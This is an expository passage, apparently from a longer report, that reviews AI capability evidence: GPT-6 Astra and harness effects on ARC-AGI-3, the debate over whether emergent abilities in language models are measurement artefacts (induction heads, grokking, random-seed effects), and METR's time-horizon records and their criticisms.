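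Kamradt reports in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan. With the standard harness, raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased the score from 38.6% to 62.7%. It also cut the cost of the whole test from about $48,000 to $26,000, because Astra needed fewer moves when it reasoned more about each one.

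### What changes when a model can remember

OpenAI had found the effect of memory in July, when it investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It kept the model's past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

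OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later also found a large improvement.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none. That setting should have left little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the adapter's benefit may come from a better record of what happened in the game. Faisal mentions a similar idea, by Alexis Fox and colleagues, which won the 2026 competition's prize for papers. They gave a model a complete history of what it saw and did, and let it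 search that history with code.

NVIDIA (2026) used Claude Opus 5 inside a more elaborate harness called AVO, an agent system it had built to write faster code for graphics chips. AVO adds lasting memory, tools and a supervisor that can step in when progress stalls. The system completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games and scored 100%. NVIDIA compares this with a 30% baseline for the model alone, but that figure matches Opus 5's official score on the private games, which are harder, so AVO's true effect may be smaller. The gap is still large, since only six of the public games had been solved in official tests by late July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

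ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several systems besides AVO with self-reported scores of 99% to 100% on the public games in July. One of them, which cost only $400 to run, wrote a Python program to simulate each game, checked the program and used it to plan. By September, Astra was turning games into logical rules without such a harness. In April, ARC Prize had predicted this kind of shift from harness to model, noting that step-by-step reasoning began as an outside technique before OpenAI built it into o1.

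### Whether memory belongs to the learner

ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that a standard setup, without settings specific to one company, makes comparisons fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a further dispute about whether the official test used an older connection to OpenAI's models that lacked features already available for Claude. If it did, the supposedly standard setup favoured Claude.

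OpenAI has the better argument, that a learner should be tested with its earlier reasoning available. People taking the test remember why they pressed a key, and erasing their thoughts after each move would be a poor way to measure their intelligence. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view. The standard harness is still useful for measuring how well a model chooses what to write down, but a good learner could be bad at that.

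A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of the test. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses after seeing only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Such uneven results are mostly evidence of the designers' skill.

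The best dividing line is probably whether a harness would work unchanged on unrelated tasks. Preserving a conversation clearly meets that standard, since OpenAI's products already do it for all kinds of work. AVO is a less clear case, because NVIDIA kept the same agent but gave it new tools for the games. ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep both columns in its results, because each company's adapter preserves reasoning in its own way and outsiders can't read what the software carries from one move to the next.

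### Training on similar puzzles

ARC Prize believes commercial models were trained on puzzles much like those in its first two tests, so it made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately different from the public ones. It also refuses to report official scores on the public games and has published a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human moves.

These precautions don't rule out training on thousands of newly invented games. Games suit reinforcement learning because a program can check whether the player has won. The jump in scores within six months of the launch is compatible with some such training.

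If a model practised on many invented games and then learned a truly different one in fewer actions than people need, that would still be transfer, as in Thrun's experiment with photographs. The result would be weaker evidence of transfer if the private games were close variants of the practice games. The same harness had very different effects on two games, which suggests that narrow preparation doesn't transfer well to other games, but this is little evidence about preparation on a huge scale.

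GPT-6 Astra beat the typical human tester on nearly every ARC-AGI-3 level, but it won far fewer games of Slay the Spire and its sequel than the best human players. Comparing an AI with experts is harsher than comparing it with members of the public. Even so, learning the rules of a small puzzle quickly evidently doesn't ensure mastery of a long and complicated game.

### Small systems with little prior knowledge

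Some small systems score surprisingly well without a language model's large-scale pretraining. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from random weights in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. It learned from about a thousand puzzles, including the worked examples from the test puzzles but not the test answers. Each puzzle had its own small set of learned numbers, and all the puzzles shared the rest of the network, so what it learned from one could help with others.

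On the public test puzzles, this network scored far above GPT-4o's 5%, though GPT-4o had trained on vast amounts of text. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-4o attempted different puzzles and didn't train on them first. But it supports Chollet's point that a score alone is little evidence of how efficiently a system learns. Vakde still considers ARC-AGI unsolved as a test of data efficiency, even though the best language models now score 98.5% on its first version.

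The same network scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Larger networks of this type do better. Faisal reports that one with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. None of these networks can write a letter or fix a program. They learn efficiently within one family of tasks, but this meets only half of ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which also requires breadth.

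Prior knowledge can also come from a programmer. Case and Danger's program AlexNot, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, searches for the rule that best compresses the examples. It uses hand-written pattern detectors and no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each. Combined with the network that won the 2025 contest, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, more than the 24% the network had scored in that contest. AlexNot uses very little data, but its detectors would count as priors in Chollet's formula.

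### What the test leaves out

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra matched human efficiency on games it hadn't seen before, which is the foundation's standard for beating ARC-AGI-3. It learned rules it hadn't been told and reused them on later levels. This is strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat routines from their training, at least for models as capable as Astra and games of this size.

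But the ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't measure whether playing one game makes the next one easier. The designers deliberately gave the games little in common, and ARC Prize scores each game separately, so a system that forgot everything between games could still get 100%. The benchmark tests transfer from earlier training to a new game, and from one level to the next, but not the cumulative learning that Thórisson and colleagues described. The much lower gains in Continual Learning Bench therefore don't contradict the high scores on ARC-AGI-3.

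Skill at one version of ARC-AGI doesn't always carry over to another either. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were almost equal on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, scoring 81.7% and 83.9%. On the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% and Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44%. Part of that gap may come from different harnesses, but for most models tested with both, changing the harness makes a much smaller difference. The two models may have learned to solve grid puzzles in different ways, only one of which helps in an interactive game.

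ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. Such a test would be harder to calibrate, because ordinary people can solve the first three versions on their first attempt, but few could be relied on to produce an original idea during a test session. The foundation may have to compare AI with unusually inventive people or change what it counts as easy for humans.

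### How sudden the gains were

Whether o3's result was a jump depends on which earlier systems we compare it with. Scores rose from 0% for GPT-3 to 5% for GPT-4o in four years, or 1.25 points a year. By AI Impacts' method, o3's gain of 70.7 points over GPT-4o puts it about 56 years ahead of that trend. But competition winners' scores rose from about 20% to 53.5% over the same four years, and o3 was less than three years ahead of that trend. The puzzle sets differed slightly, but not enough to explain the difference between the two estimates.

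With the standard harness, the score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in between. The most widely repeated comparison exaggerates the speed of progress because it sets Sol's 7.8% against Astra's 99.9%, which was obtained with a different harness. TNW made this comparison in its early coverage before pointing out the difference.

The scoring formula makes this rise look steeper than it was. If each system had finished every level and been equally efficient on all of them, the scores would mean that Sol used 3.6 times as many actions as people, Opus 5 used 1.8 times as many and Astra 1.3 times. Some systems failed whole levels, so these figures are only illustrative. They suggest that the ability to learn improved rapidly in several steps, rather than appearing all at once. But the test was only five months old when Astra took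 it, which is too short a time to establish a trend.

ARC Prize designs each new version around tasks that current AI can't do, so scores on every version start near zero. If models are improving quickly in general, each version will be solved within a short period, whether the underlying progress is gradual or sudden.

Reasoning models are still the best candidate in these results for a single discovery that changed what AI could learn. Years of larger pretraining had barely improved language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1, and ARC Prize found that models without step-by-step reasoning still did poorly on it in March 2026. But this discovery was not the general threshold Byrnes expects. Fifteen months after o3, the best reasoning models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and solving it took further improvements in both models and memory.

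## Whether sudden jumps in language models are real or come from the measure

ARC-AGI-3's scoring formula makes a steady gain in efficiency look like a leap. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether scoring also explains other sudden gains by language models. It explains some of them, but others are abrupt inside the network under any measure. The clearest cases of these abrupt changes are single skills in small models.

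### Flat curves that suddenly rise

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected published results from several families of models and plotted each model's score against the computing power used to train it. On some tasks the score stayed near chance over a wide range of computing power, then rose well above chance.

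| Task | No better than chance | Clearly better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | Smaller GPT-3 models | GPT-3 with 13 billion weights |
| The same with four or five digits | GPT-3 with 13 billion | GPT-3 with 175 billion |
| An exam covering 57 subjects | Models with about 10 billion or fewer | Models with 70 to 280 billion |
| Judging a word's meaning in context | GPT-3 with 175 billion | PaLM with 540 billion |

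GPT-3 needed about 13 times as much computing power to handle one or two extra digits. The last row shows why it is risky to read too much into a flat curve. GPT-3's developers suspected that it failed because of its design and suggested training a different kind of model, but PaLM later succeeded with much the same design on a larger scale.

Some techniques were emergent too. Prompting a model to write out its intermediate steps improved its mathematics only when it had roughly 100 billion weights.

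Each point on these graphs is a separate model, often several times larger than the one before, so a gradual improvement between two sizes would look like a jump. Wei and colleagues also stressed that the size at which an ability appears isn't fixed, since better training data can lower it.

### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered a simpler explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose a task has $L$ steps and a model gets each one right with probability $p$. If the steps are independent and the scorer gives credit only when all are right, the expected score is $p^L$. The table shows how this score changes as $p$ improves smoothly.

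| Accuracy per step | All 5 steps right | All 50 steps right | Average errors in 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0.001% | 10 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 95% | 77% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 0.05 |

As accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, the average number of errors on a 50-step task falls from 5 to 0.5, while the score on such tasks rises more than a hundredfold. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has about a 60% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, so it would seem to have no ability.

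Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how many symbols in each answer needed correcting, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict marking but asked many more questions, even the smallest models beat chance.

They also created a jump deliberately by changing the measure. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, a new "ability" appeared suddenly in the same results.

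Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two measures, both all-or-nothing. They could rescore only some of the models and tasks, so this figure is not the share of abilities that disappeared under a different measure. They said explicitly that language models might still have emergent abilities.

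Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the probability small models gave to the right answers was improving while their scores were still close to chance. They doubted that strict scoring fully explained the jumps, partly because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, which have no long answer to get wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, since a model gets no credit until it ranks the right option first.

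A jump that comes from strict scoring can still matter. Snell, Wallace and colleagues point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that the results people care about are often all-or-nothing. A program with one wrong line in 50 may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. For someone who needs the finished work, going from 8% to 61% is a real change. But anyone who had measured the accuracy of single steps could have predicted it, much as Grace thought people tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the jump made by intercontinental missiles. The criticism therefore weakens the claim that jumps are unpredictable more than the claim that they happen.

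### Thresholds that remain under smoother measures

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by their loss instead of their size. Loss is the average penalty for predicting text badly. The researchers trained more than 30 models on the same mix of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

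On eight of the tasks, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, across two languages. On all four, models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, or 3.2 bits per token. For the exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability each model gave to the correct option, which can change by any amount, and found the same threshold. Snell and colleagues likewise found that emergence on two common tests still appeared when they measured probabilities instead.

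However, the scores climbed gradually once the loss passed 2.2. In AI Impacts' terms, this is a change of rate rather than a jump in level. It would still surprise a forecaster, because the flat part of the curve doesn't show when the climb will begin.

### Induction heads

The best evidence that some changes are abrupt comes from inside the network. Transformers contain attention heads, which select which earlier tokens to use when predicting the next one. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied a pair of heads that together continue a repeated pattern. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again, the pair makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley".

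1. A head in an early layer has already labelled each word with the word before it, so "Dursley" carries the label "after Mrs".
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, searches for a word with the label "after Mrs" and finds "Dursley".
3. The induction head raises the probability that the next word is "Dursley".

This works for any sequence of words, including random ones that never occurred in training. It is a simple form of in-context learning, because the model uses information from its current input.

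Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The difference was less than 0.22 bits until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it was about 0.58 bits, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed during the same period. The change made a visible bump in the overall loss curve, which averages over every kind of text. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump, because loss falls with any increase in the probability a model gives the correct token.

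The new skill also caused some errors. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at predicting repeated names but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

Two experiments suggest that induction heads cause the improvement. One-layer models normally never form these heads, which need two layers. Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single layer was enough, and one-layer models then acquired in-context learning. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The evidence is weaker for large models, because the researchers had only about 15 snapshots from each training run and some other change at the same time might have been responsible.

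The mechanism may also explain why the change is abrupt. The induction head relies on the labels that the earlier head gives to words, so the ability appears only when both heads are in place.

### Grokking

A network can also learn its training examples perfectly and begin to generalise only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues gave this delay its name in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers on arithmetic with remainders, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Each number was an arbitrary symbol that gave no information about its size or order. In the most extreme case, the network learned half of all possible division problems almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps. It did little better than chance on the other half until about step 100,000, and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

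Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network worked. Its task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total exceeded 112. The network turned each number into an angle around a circle and combined the angles, which is how people add hours on a clock. Nine hours is a turn of 270 degrees and five hours is 150. Together they make 420 degrees, a full circle plus 60, so the hand points to two.

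For each possible answer $c$ to the sum of $a$ and $b$, the network in effect calculated

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

This equals 1, its highest value, when $c$ is correct. The number $k$ sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. One value of $k$ isn't enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. With $k = 14$, an answer wrong by 8 gets 0.998, but with $k = 35$ it gets −0.99. The network added up the results for five values of $k$, and only the right answer scored high for all five.

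Once Nanda and colleagues knew the network's method, they could measure how much of it was present at each stage of training. They removed the five frequencies from the network's output to see how much it depended on them, then removed everything else to see how well the five worked alone. In the table, an epoch is one pass through the training examples.

| Epochs | Inside the network | Visible from outside |
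|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training sums | It knows the training sums but fails on new ones |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circle method gradually takes over from memory | Almost nothing changes |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers disappear | It suddenly solves new sums |

The last stage depends on weight decay, a common training rule that pulls every weight towards zero. The circle method needs less total weight than memorising thousands of sums, so weight decay favours it and removes the memorised answers. Weight decay can't explain every case, because the most extreme example from Power and colleagues didn't use it.

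The sudden success followed about 8,000 epochs of gradual progress that the scores didn't show. This gives some support to people who expect gradual progress. But Yudkowsky's objection about hindsight applies here on a small scale, because Nanda and colleagues found the smooth measures only after analyzing how the finished network worked, and even then they couldn't predict when the visible change would come.

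Grokking also depends heavily on the training setup. Both groups found that the delay disappeared when the network had enough data. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. Language models are trained on so much text that they can't memorise most of it, so they probably don't typically show a long delay after memorisation. But hidden progress doesn't require memorisation. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks gradually built up useful internal features before suddenly mastering the whole task, even though they were trained on each example only once.

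### Jumps that depend on the random start

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which a model starts training. Most scaling graphs show one training run for each size of model. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, instead trained 200 small transformers of each size, changing only the seed. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that couldn't, with few in between.

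As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose fairly smoothly. For example, it might go from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% over five sizes. A developer who trained one model of each size would probably see some failures and then an apparent breakthrough, at a size that depends partly on luck. If all the successful models got full marks, the average score over many models of each size would rise by a steady 20 points from one size to the next.

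This explanation differs from Schaeffer's. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong marking with a continuous measure, so each model really had either learned the skill or failed to learn it. Success also required a minimum size. Successful models first appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, but most models succeeded only at larger sizes.

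In the same study, Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of a language model with half a billion weights, randomised the last layer of each, and retrained them on a mixture of news and exam questions. When 5% of the mixture was exam questions, nearly every copy scored close to zero. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored around chance or better. Guessing would give 25%, so the copies that scored zero weren't producing valid answers. Much of this jump came from learning the format of the exam. This is also a reason for caution about the threshold Du and colleagues found on exams, though it wouldn't explain why they found the same threshold on word problems.

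In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of sudden jumps in Pythia, a family of language models with published snapshots from throughout training. They compared models trained from ten random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All the models with 160 million weights or more learned to continue a repeated sequence, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models also tended to learn the task earlier. In each run that succeeded, the probability of the right answer jumped between one snapshot and the next.

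The researchers then took an earlier snapshot that still failed and made its attention heads attend to the same words as in the later one. This alone recovered most of the missing performance. The models had already learned much of what the task required before their attention heads attended to the right words.

In one artificial task, each digit of the answer depended on three of 16 earlier digits. A small transformer learned the right connections in sudden steps, but when researchers nudged its attention towards the right digits, it learned smoothly and almost at once. At least in this case, the jumps came from a search in which a partly correct guess helped little.

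*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. Nobody can yet say in general which jumps reflect a real change in the network.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues found a way to get some warning of these jumps. They fine-tuned models that still scored at chance on a task, using different amounts of data. With more data, the ability appeared in weaker models. They fitted a curve to this pattern and extended it back to the few examples that fit in a prompt, to estimate the loss at which models would succeed without fine-tuning. On four standard tests, their estimates were within 0.14 bits of the actual loss.

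In the best cases, this method predicted an ability when the models had a quarter of the computing power they would need for it. That is useful, but GPT-3 needed about 13 times as much computing power to go from three-digit sums to four- or five-digit ones. The method also requires a test and training data for the ability, so it can't predict one that nobody has thought to look for.

Measurements inside a model can also warn that an ability is about to appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, from September 2026, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds. The time at which the first attention head of the induction pair formed predicted the order in which the models acquired the full skill, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would be a perfect match. The typical warning came 975 steps ahead, or about 15% of the training run. This is progress since 2023,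 when Nanda and colleagues could not predict the timing of grokking, but the method works only for a named ability with a known precursor. Nobody has a list of precursors for scientific judgement or for learning a new job.

Forecasts are still poor for most practical abilities. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance on specific tasks remains difficult to predict even with carefully chosen measures. Forecasts based only on larger models can also miss improvements that come from prompting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, at which models suddenly improved once people prompted them to work step by step.

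### From single skills to general intelligence

Many small jumps can add up to a smooth curve. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently used ones first. Suppose, for example, that the second skill is needed a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on. If learning a skill reduces the network's error by the same amount each time that skill is needed, then each new skill lowers the average error by less than the one before.

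| Skills learned | Avoidable loss remaining | Share of the remainder removed by the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.1% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of skills cuts the remaining loss by about a factor of ten, a power law like those that describe real language models. The model learns each skill suddenly, but after the first hundred, no single one would make a noticeable difference on the graph. Michaud and colleagues found tentative evidence that the skills in real models follow such a pattern. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra grouped training examples whose loss changed at similar times and found many sudden improvements that the average loss had hidden.

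If general intelligence is the sum of thousands of partial transfers, overall ability should rise steadily, even though a particular skill may appear suddenly. This depends on the skills arriving at different times. If thousands of them depended on one missing component, they would improve together when it arrived, and the average would jump too.

Induction heads are the closest known example of such a component. They form abruptly, help with almost any text, and provide a way of learning. To that extent, they support the people who expect a threshold. But even tiny two-layer models have them, and those models are nowhere near generally intelligent. After the bump, the loss goes back to falling smoothly. Evidently, a component of general learning can appear suddenly without the rest of intelligence appearing too.

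A jump during training is also different from a jump in the AI that people use. In large models, induction heads form in roughly the first 1% or 2% of training, so every finished model has them and users never see the change. A similar jump later in training could matter more. If it happened halfway through, the developer might notice a bump in the loss, while everyone else would find out from the next release.

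The experiments on grokking and seeds apply less well to work such as running a business or planning research. They mostly concern tasks with one correct method, which a network either finds or doesn't, whereas this work has no single method and a model can be partly good at it. The arithmetic of long tasks probably applies better, because most valuable work has many steps and a serious mistake in any of them can spoil the result. Steady gains in reliability could therefore rapidly increase the number of jobs AI can finish, without any new mechanism in the network.

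## What the records of AI capability since 2019 show

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the longest record of how much work AI can finish on its own. The record begins with GPT-2 in 2019 and measures tasks by how long they take people. Epoch AI's record is shorter but covers more subjects, because it combines scores from many benchmarks. Both show faster progress since 2024, but neither yet shows a jump close to the size of ten years of earlier progress.

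### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human expert working time, that the model completes with 50% success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

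$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the horizon, and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is two hours and $k$ is 1, the model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and a model is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. A model's reliability also varies between tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was at first about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR hires are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one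 that would take a new freelancer two hours. An experienced employee might need much less time.

### A doubling time that got shorter

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
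|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Some of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line between them steeper. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the other 26.

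AI progress during 2025 was fast but not sudden. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought there were reasonable arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning might push the horizon to eight hours by that August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than before but hadn't involved any very large jumps.

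In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the best horizon would rise from about 5 hours to 24 by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, as Cotra acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The model came out two and a half months after the previous record holder. At the old rate, that gain would have taken about eight months, so the model was roughly six months ahead of the trend.

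The uncertainty was much larger than that lead. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would put the model slightly behind the old trend, and the high end nearly two years ahead. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" in a quote published by the newsletter Understanding AI. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

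None of this is near a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard of ten years' progress in one jump, but that standard is very demanding for a measure that grows this fast. At one doubling every 196 days, ten years' progress is about 19 doublings, or a factor of roughly 400,000. A model with a five-hour horizon would have to jump to tasks that take an expert a thousand working years. A much smaller jump could therefore transform the economy without meeting the standard. The record supports people who expect gradual progress mainly because smaller jumps that would also surprise them haven't clearly appeared either.

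### Whether human time is a good ruler

A straight line on METR's chart is meaningful only if each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by about the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time. It is therefore much easier for AI to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

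This probably exaggerates the speed-up of 2024. The horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so models crossed nearly all of the easy stretch in those nine months. That stretch can't explain the fast growth since then, because every later record has been above 30 minutes.

The estimates of how long tasks take people are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks with few or no successful ones. Including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, as expected, because making every task twice as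 long doubles all the horizons without changing the trend's slope. The slope would be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether it had.

More fundamentally, results on these tasks may not reflect ability on others. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time. Most were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, which companies were deliberately training their models to do. On this account, the chart partly reflects thorough training in one field and is weak evidence of how fast general ability is growing.

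### The November 2026 update

METR responded to these problems with a harder set of tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended the record with more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

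Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to a 40-hour week took 19 months, and at the old rate it would have taken until the end of 2027. But 3.6 months is longer than the 89-day doubling time in January's table. Progress may have slowed a little, or the new tasks may give a different slope, as the last set did. The update is good evidence that the faster pace has lasted, but it gives no sign that the pace is still increasing.

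This is arguably the best long record supporting the view that progress is gradual. The curve steepened around 2024 and has kept roughly its new slope for more than two years, so growth became faster but remained continuous. However, the newest part of the curve depends mostly on estimates of how long people would take to do the tasks, because few experts will spend weeks on a task just to be timed.

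### Tasks that need judgement

The update also included tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers rated. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

News accounts of the evaluation task are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Faisal's article reports a milder verdict, that none were good enough to use, and its summary adds that no model cleared the bar. But both accounts also report that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The statements are compatible if the bar is lower than the standard METR would set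 for using an evaluation in its own research.

Moving from clearly below a bar to borderline above it in a year is real progress. But it isn't possible to say how many years ahead of a trend that is, because the scale has only a few verbal grades and METR has few tasks of this kind. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

METR had seen the same unevenness in earlier tests. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. But on an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR couldn't find an upper limit to the model's ability but thought the results were consistent with progress that was roughly on trend. In a later evaluation, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step" above Fable 5.1,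 again on verifiable tasks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such results with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. According to Faisal, the horizon on real work at 80% success was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart and Epoch's index were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times longer.

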